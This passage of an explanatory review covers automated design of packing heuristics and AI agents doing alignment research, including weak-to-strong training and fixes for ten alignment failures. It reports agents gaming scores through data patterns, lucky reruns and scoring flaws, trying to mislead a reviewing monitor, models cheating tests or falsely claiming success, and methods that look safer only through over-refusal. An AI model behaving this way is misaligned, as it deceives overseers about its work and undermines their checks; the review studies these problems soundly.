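| ReEvo | 5.47% | 6.54% | 0.71% | 3.01% | 3.22% | 3.79% |
| EoH-S, one rule | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% | 1.67% |

Designing against hard lists prevents most of the damage seen with EoH and ReEvo, but RAISE's advantage over best-fit is much smaller. Best-fit does better than RAISE on three of the five distributions in the table, and on lists of 1,000 items it has the lower average for three of the four capacities. Over all 60 sets, RAISE averages 1.95% and best-fit about 2.10%.

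Even this advantage depends on ε. The table's 1.67% average became 2.86%, 2.02% and 1.93% when ε was 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, so only one of the four settings clearly beat best-fit. These averages come from the test lists, so someone choosing ε for a new class might not find the best value. The paper's claim that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times is also misleading, because it compares EoH's 5.30% on exponential lists with 0.27% for a RAISE rule, not with EoH's own results before the change.

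The paper states that RAISE remains competitive on ordinary instances, but its packing results include no Weibull lists. Its other experiments do include instances from the training distribution. On those instances, RAISE's schedules for ten machines and 20 jobs were 0.6% shorter than EoH's, while its score for routing ten vehicles was 0.5% worse. Both differences are too small to show whether robustness worsens performance on ordinary instances.

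The packing rule that RAISE produced is much like best-fit. It favours fuller bins and gives a large bonus for exact fits, but it also rewards bins that would still have room for further items at least 0.6 times the size of the current one. One term, which the paper calls a penalty for awkward gaps, is actually another bonus for tight fits.

### Who chose the harder lists

People chose the nine shapes, which include uniform, Gaussian and triangular ones, like three of the five test distributions. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that their search is not anchored to any predefined family of distributions. When they replaced the shapes with unstructured random changes, the average excess over the 60 sets rose from 1.95% to 3.98%. The excess was 3.60% when they left out the search for hard lists altogether, so the search helped only when people had specified what kinds of change to look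 for.

It is unclear how much the distance limit helps, because the paper describes two versions without it in almost the same terms, yet one averages 2.01% and the other 5.96%.

People also set the boundaries of the other two systems' classes. The Weibull test lists for EoH-S differ from its training lists only in length and bin capacity. The 1,350 unseen subclasses of Zhang and colleagues cover a much wider range, but they are a random 30% of a grid built from five chosen features, so most have close neighbours among the subclasses used for design. All these tests vary only what the researchers thought to vary, and the features they chose differ between systems. RAISE draws the items of every list in random order, so its search would practically never produce the ascending lists on which Zhang and colleagues found best-fit to be weakest.

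## AI agents that design weak-to-strong training methods

People can check a packing rule by counting the bins it uses, but they may not be able to judge the work of an AI system far more capable than they are. This is a central difficulty in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a team of AI agents had designed training methods for a simplified version of this problem. The agents' best method scored far higher than human-tuned methods on the task the agents worked on, but results on other tasks were mixed.

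### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers commonly train chat assistants by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying what happens beyond that point by using a weak model in place of the human rater. Their procedure has three steps:

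1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, including some it gets wrong, and train a stronger model (the student) on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the stronger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

*Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

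$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model's ceiling}-\text{weak model}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of test examples, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. One more percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR in this example, but would add 0.25 if the ceiling were 64%, so equal PGRs on two tasks can reflect very different gains in accuracy. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

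A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from earlier training, and training on the teacher's labels only has to draw this out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chat replies people prefer.

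Burns and colleagues name two ways the weak model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Future models may be very good at imitating human errors, while today's strong models may not easily imitate a weak model's errors. Today's models have also learned from text that shows human-level performance, so their abilities may be unusually easy to draw out.

PGR also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement. A designer can therefore use it only on problems that people can already grade, and cannot use it to check whether the method carries over to the others. Unlike a packing rule, which can be useful even if it works only on its design class, a weak-to-strong method has to work outside its design class to serve its purpose.

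### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel, each based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two openly available models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads two chat replies and predicts which one people prefer. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

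Each agent had its own isolated environment, with tools for training models and code for existing methods, but without the correct labels for the training or test examples. It could submit predictions any number of times to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers didn't prescribe a sequence of steps, because fixed workflows had led to worse results in early trials.

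For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, another trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about, a third drew out the student's own judgements without labels, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 agent-hours. This cost roughly $18,000 for computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

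The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, but the comparison favours the agents. They could invent and combine methods freely, starting from the researchers' code, while the researchers only tuned four known methods. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bounded human comparison".

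One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that the human baseline could have been improved. It trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all the examples in smaller steps. The method scored 0.68, though it only modestly extends one of the four human-tuned methods. The experiment is good evidence that agents can beat a week of human tuning, but it doesn't show what people could achieve with the same freedom and as many hours.

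Wen and colleagues also compared their agents with evolutionary search. If a promising idea fails because of a numerical problem during training, evolutionary search may discard it, whereas an agent can read the training log, fix the problem and rerun the experiment. Because the agents use this extra feedback, their search isn't black-box, and the original No Free Lunch theorem doesn't cover it. Wen and colleagues report seeing this advantage consistently in development runs but haven't confirmed it at full scale.

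### Other datasets and a larger model

For a training method, an instance is one combination of teacher, student and dataset. The agents therefore designed their methods on a single instance, however many chat examples it contained. Some test examples came from different collections than the training examples, but the agents received scores on all of them throughout. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set, data used to choose among methods. The 0.97 is therefore a result inside the design class.

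The researchers tested two of the methods on other datasets, in which a model judges whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code is correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' numerical settings. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment.

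| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, small models (design class) | Best method | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Best method | PGR 0.94 |
| Code | Best method | PGR 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Second method | PGR 0.75 |
| Code | Second method | Made performance worse |
| Chat preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 | EM posterior | Gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

On code, the best method lost half its score but still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the judgements the student made before any training on the task, and these were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

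Anthropic describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective. But according to the researchers' own account, it was EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, compared with 0.97 for the best method. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work in a production model.

EM posterior combines the teacher's label for each example with the untrained student's own preference. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

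$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8}\approx0.27,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student has no preference and gives A a 50% chance, the same calculation gives 0.60, and the teacher's label stands. The method trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student to revise them, and repeats the process once.

According to Wen and colleagues, the Sonnet 4 trial failed because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. They suspect their method of eliciting these preferences was too simple, since the model had to choose A or B without reasoning first. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The trial also changed the models, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The 0.5-point gain came from the best configuration they tried, so an unlucky choice of settings is a less likely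 explanation.

The best method's results on mathematics and code are more encouraging than FSW's results on unfamiliar packing lists, but two new datasets are too few to show how well it works in general. Even if PGR always lay between 0 and 1 and the datasets were random draws from one class, the earlier sampling bound would allow an error as large as 0.96. The researchers also adjusted the settings for the new datasets. If that required correct labels, nobody could do the same for tasks that people can't grade.

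### Scores gained by unintended means

Some agents raised their scores without finding a better way to learn from the teacher. They exploited accidental patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring process, or selected lucky training runs. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and after they changed the environment to stop those, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

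On mathematics and code, the agents had found ways to score highly by exploiting accidental patterns in the data instead of using the teacher or the student's existing abilities. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was more resistant to such tricks. The tricks also worked on the separate, harder test questions in the same subject, because those questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend designing methods on several domains and testing the finished methods on entirely new datasets.

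*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two agents that worked without supervision on the same task, using Quran recitation data. One kept to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other raised its score by any available means, including memorising the examples used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs. An evaluation that is reliable with one agent may therefore be misleading with another.

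### Whether this research is already practical

Wen and colleagues conclude that "automated research on outcome-gradable problems is already practical". The experiment supports this if practical means that agents can find high-scoring methods at moderate cost when experiments are quick and success has a numerical measure. Anthropic itself calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation". The evidence that the resulting methods are useful in practice is much weaker, since the only trial on a production model found no significant improvement. (A later system, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes, targeted ten specific failures, and Anthropic reports that automated research closed 65% of a production model's safety gap in 60 hours.)

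The restriction to gradable outcomes is important. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing resources for each paper. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also argues that people may miss errors in research that is hard to judge.

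Wen and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their own difficulties support this. Scoring methods on several datasets and model pairs would have favoured those that didn't depend on a particular dataset or pair, and a more secure scoring process would have prevented some of the tricks. But each added dataset or model pair requires more training runs. These take under two hours with the small models but would need far more computing power with production-size models, which could limit the research even if people knew exactly what to measure.

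The claim also understates the value of human ideas. The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction that was short and deliberately vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one example, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels. When nine agents worked without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. The directions thus appear to have added nearly 0.3 to the PGR, but each condition had only one team of agents, so some of the difference could be chance.

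Other agents have done well despite converging early. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents that trained small language models all chose the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried alternatives but dropped the ones that scored lower, which was all of them. Their models matched the small Qwen3 models that Qwen3's developer had made with the help of its larger ones. Human directions may therefore matter more when the best approach isn't well known, as in weak-to-strong supervision.

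### What people still decided

The researchers did much more than set research directions, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes as the only meaningful role left to a human in the experiment. They chose the problem, the models and the datasets, adopted PGR from Burns and colleagues, and removed patterns that would have made the tasks too easy. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level of the coding task, so that a model couldn't predict the answer from the difficulty alone. They also examined the agents' entries and decided which methods to test elsewhere.

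Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of early-stage automation, in which agents improve performance on a measure while people set the targets and judge whether the results will generalise. They place inventing new measures such as PGR at a later stage. In terms of the packing examples, the agents took over the search for a rule, while people still defined the design class and the score.

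Judging generalisation can be hard to delegate, even when every result is a number. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first for a dataset with ten classes and then, using a larger model, for one with 100. Turning off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, improved accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase, but turning it on improved accuracy by 0.77 points in the second. The agent had carried over its settings from the first phase and retested them only after a person prompted it to.

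## AI agents that design fixes for ten alignment failures

Two of the researchers behind the weak-to-strong experiment later worked on a study that followed their advice to use several datasets for design and new ones for testing. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Claude agents had designed training methods against ten *alignment failures*, unwanted behaviours such as deception or sycophancy that developers try to remove by training. The methods also improved small models on tests the agents had never seen, but sometimes by much less than on the tests used for design.

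### How the agents worked

For each failure, the researchers chose one open model with two to seven billion parameters and three to five public benchmarks, with about 200 test examples each on average. The model and these benchmarks together form the design class. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chooses a method to try.
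2. It writes a short paper about the method before any results exist. Monitoring models check the code and reject methods that use benchmark data, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or differ from their description.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can read it.

The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions.

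*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the study, describes the best method against deception in detail. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, can answer a neutral question correctly and still go along with a false statement in the prompt. The method therefore trains it on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. If the prompt claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the training answer corrects the claim. If the prompt names Canberra, the answer accepts it and continues. A model that learned to contradict every statement would get one prompt in every pair wrong.

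The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect result the best method closed for each failure. The researchers later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Target model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
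| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the content | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
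| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

### A score that rewards breadth

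For each benchmark b, the share of the gap closed is

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect result. On one hallucination benchmark the baseline is 0.577, so a trained model that scores about 0.79 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product.

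Suppose one method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, while another closes 0.5 on all three. The ordinary average favours the first method, at 0.53 to 0.50. The geometric mean favours the second, at 0.5 to 0, because a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero, however well it does on the others. A designer could score packing rules this way, with best-fit as the baseline and several kinds of list as the benchmarks. FSW would then score zero if best-fit packed even one of those kinds better.

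The geometric mean also makes the hardest benchmark very influential. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26% implies only about 8% on the third. Gaining another eight percentage points on the third benchmark would raise the overall score to about 33%, while the same gain on the first would raise it only to 27%.

### Tests outside the design class

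For each failure, the researchers held out a benchmark that the agents neither saw nor optimised. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. If training were equally likely to help or harm, the probability of this result would be 1 in 1,024.

Some held-out benchmarks are further from the design class than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tests a model that uses tools, which the design benchmarks do not. For power seeking, it consists of other games from a collection that the agents were already optimising. The researchers also required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the design benchmarks. A method for deception therefore had to work on new cases of lying under pressure, but not on cases where someone instructs the model to lie. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that people decided how different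 the new problems could be. Most held-out benchmarks are also public, so Claude may have learned about them during training.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, avoids this last problem by creating new scenarios. One language model converses with the target model and tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is a cleaner test than the held-out scores because the researchers had used those scores to choose which methods to audit.

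They also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two failures, with 100 three-turn conversations for each method.

| Model | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method in the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

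For prompt injection, the winning method closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the safest possible score of 1, similar to the 79% it closed on the design benchmarks. For deception, it closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the design benchmarks. A judge's rating and a benchmark score are not strictly comparable, but the difference for deception is too large to ignore.

The winning methods also did hardly better in the audits than methods in the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show that further optimisation stops helping.

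Another experiment also showed a risk of relying on design scores. The researchers restricted some agents to methods that a judge rated as surprising. On power seeking, the resulting method tied with the ordinary one at 41% but was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, it scored 34%, compared with 23% for the ordinary method after a similar number of attempts, but it was less safe in the audit and barely better than no training. Packing rules likewise wasted similar amounts on their design class but very different amounts with larger bins.

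Finally, the researchers repeated the training on larger models, and the improvement on the held-out benchmarks persisted for all ten failures. This is encouraging because the methods worked on models that the agents hadn't used. But for six of the failures, the larger model was at most twice the size of the original, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

### Optimising a single benchmark

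To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues gave one team only Open-Prompt-Injection. That team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set, both based on a game called Tensor Trust, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. The ordinary average of the three results is about 20%, but the geometric mean would have given the method a score of zero.

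In a result the researchers chart but don't discuss, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A designer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised. The ten wins out of ten are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear, because each failure had only one held-out benchmark.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a clearer result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, on a scale from 0 to 1.

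The choice of benchmarks in the design class therefore matters more than the number of test questions, since 200 questions from one benchmark give only one observation of how a method's effect varies between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which one will produce a method that generalises.

The benchmarks should also come from different sources. All three design benchmarks for deception come from one collection, MASK, while those for prompt injection come from two. This may help explain why the deception method lost so much of its advantage in the audit, although two alignment failures are too few to tell.

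### An agent that builds its own test class

People chose the benchmarks in the ten-failure study. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described an agent in March that generates its own training and test problems from a single example of unsafe behaviour. It works in three stages:

1. The agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of request provoke the behaviour. For each hypothesis it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones, and it uses the target model's responses to form new hypotheses.
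2. It sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses for testing, choosing ones that differ from the rest.
3. It trains the target model repeatedly, adjusting the settings and the mix of examples after each attempt.

The harmless requests guard against a model that simply refuses more often. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the finished model was sycophantic in 5.3% of the harmful cases the agent had set aside. On an external sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score on an external political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two general capability tests hardly changed. The improvements on the external benchmarks are substantial, but the remaining 42% sycophancy rate suggests that the agent's own test cases were easier, though the two tests define sycophancy somewhat differently.

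The results were much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where the failure rate fell by just over two percentage points. The agent had filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary examples to keep the model from losing other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues tried Llama with settings that people had tuned by hand for the Qwen model, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. Settings chosen by people can therefore fail outside their design class as badly as those chosen by a machine.

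### Side effects

A training method can improve safety scores by making a model less useful. The ten-failure study therefore checked each trained model on 300 questions of general knowledge (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with precise instructions (IFEval). It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

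With so few questions, a score could fall by about 11 to 13 percentage points before the check rejected the method. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The method for fixing reward hacking also reduced mathematics scores by 10 points. No single decline is conclusive, but ten declines out of ten are as unlikely to be chance as the ten improvements out of ten on the held-out benchmarks.

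Anthropic nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". The paper says, more accurately, that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not establish that they are unchanged. The agents had no reason to avoid capability losses that the check allowed.

A model can also easily look safer by refusing more requests. In the single-benchmark experiment on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, a trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

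The same problem appeared when agents worked on ten safety dimensions at once. In two week-long runs, teams of 12 agents trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using Petri's ratings as the score. The average rating improved from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.02 but failed the refusal check. The best method that passed all the checks reached 21.61. Without the refusal check, the agents would have delivered a model that seemed much safer partly because it refused more harmless requests.

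In these runs, Petri was part of the design class, so it was no longer an outside test. This was also true when Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5's solution, because the agent had optimised for that audit over more than 50 attempts. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the experiment measured only ten failures, and production training has to cover many others.

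### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and followed the same rules as the agents. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. They could not test or revise their ideas, so the study's team implemented each one, trained the target model three times and scored the results.

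The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But this compares the best of roughly 150 tested methods with between one and seven untested proposals. The scoring rules especially disadvantaged untested proposals, because a loss on one safety benchmark or a failed capability check reduced the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. A researcher who could see such a result might have fixed it by changing a setting.

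Anthropic reports the deception result as 85% for automated researchers and 20% for human ones. The 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Since the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, the best human proposal must have closed about 68%. The agents' lead is therefore about 14 percentage points when the best methods are compared, rather than the 65 points between the two averages.

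Even that lead could be partly luck, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours methods that happened to score too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was. An error of that size would account for more than half of the lead on deception, but would hardly matter for jailbreaks, where the agents reached 67% and the best human idea reached 10%.

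The best human idea for deception also had the same core as the agents' best method. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own answers as examples. The agents needed 9.7 hours to overtake the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their first ideas were not better than the best human ones. Their advantage came at least partly from testing and revising many methods.

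This is still a practical advantage. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, plus GPU costs. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat the experiment as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

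In another experiment, the researchers gave 30 agent runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but in the weak-to-strong experiment, human directions appeared to help considerably. One possible reason for the difference is that these failures already have a large literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents without an assigned idea had still read human research, so the result does not show that human ideas are unnecessary.

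### Cheating

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 agent runs, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that reviews proposals. Some runs belong to more than one group. Only one of these attempts, a lucky rerun of an already good method, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

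The true share may be higher, since the researchers could count only the cheating their monitoring models detected. Those models relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often described their plans openly. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

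The title of the first release said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later version dropped that word and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The researchers also replaced a statement that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works" with one saying that evaluations specified in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide this.

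The new wording is better. Language models grade the answers on some benchmarks, and people choose which benchmarks to use and check them for errors. The narrower title also makes it clearer that the agents need a usable measure of the failure before they start. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark at all, and the study does not cover research whose results are hard to judge.

Even a measurable failure may be hard to fix this way if it appears only during work that lasts for days. The agents could try about 150 methods because training took half an hour and evaluation was similarly quick. With much longer tests, they could try far fewer. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer would have to repeat the safety tests after any such training.

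## When automated design of a safety method is justified

In the study of ten alignment failures, a program could score a new training method within about an hour, but there is no such score for the judgement that a new AI system is safe to deploy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for how a deployed model would behave, and that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Researchers disagree about how much of this harder work AI agents can do.

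### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a detailed objection in May 2026. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The agents' research produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

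People can verify the results of *crisp* tasks, such as mathematical proofs. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear criteria for success, although people judge some of them well, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in use. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but the paper gives four reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find:

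- Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that human reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model that takes it.
- A method for aligning a superhuman system may depend on arguments that no person can follow.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

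The paper's introduction adds the volume of research that agents can produce, which leaves reviewers less time for each result.

There is already some evidence that agents present unfinished work as finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The evaluators could count these cases because they knew that the tasks had no solution, and in research people rarely know this. The argument about unexpected mistakes is weaker, since a reviewer who has seen one revealing file name can look out for the next.

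Errors matter less when later work can correct them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The mistake did little harm. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

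### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose each paper's experiment gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the agent isn't scheming and 0.3 if it is. Each reassuring result then triples the odds against scheming. Ten independent results would raise even odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

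Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the experiments give reassuring results with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent is scheming. The odds against scheming are then only

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9\times0.3^{10}+0.1\times0.9^{10}}\approx10.$$

The probability of scheming is about 9%, whereas the calculation that assumed independence gave 1 in 59,050. A hundred more papers based on the same theory could not raise the odds against scheming above 10 to 1, so a single good test of the theory would be more useful than all of them.

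One reply to the paper is that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and discount it, so the main harm will be wasted effort. Discounting helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a cautious reader who lets each result multiply the odds by only 1.5 still ends up at about 58 to 1.

Correlations can come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common research methods. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique. Others appear only in groups of papers, even if no two of them are correlated. Correlations can also arise suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks to map how uncertain claims depend on one another, but a map can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Before 2008, models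 for pricing mortgage securities included correlations, but analysts had estimated them from years when house prices were rising.

### Training agents for work that people cannot check

In one of the two remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, a developer could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over to harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good experiments on honesty. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Researchers would also need a way to judge the harder task to check whether the skill has carried over, unless they come to understand generalisation well enough to predict it.

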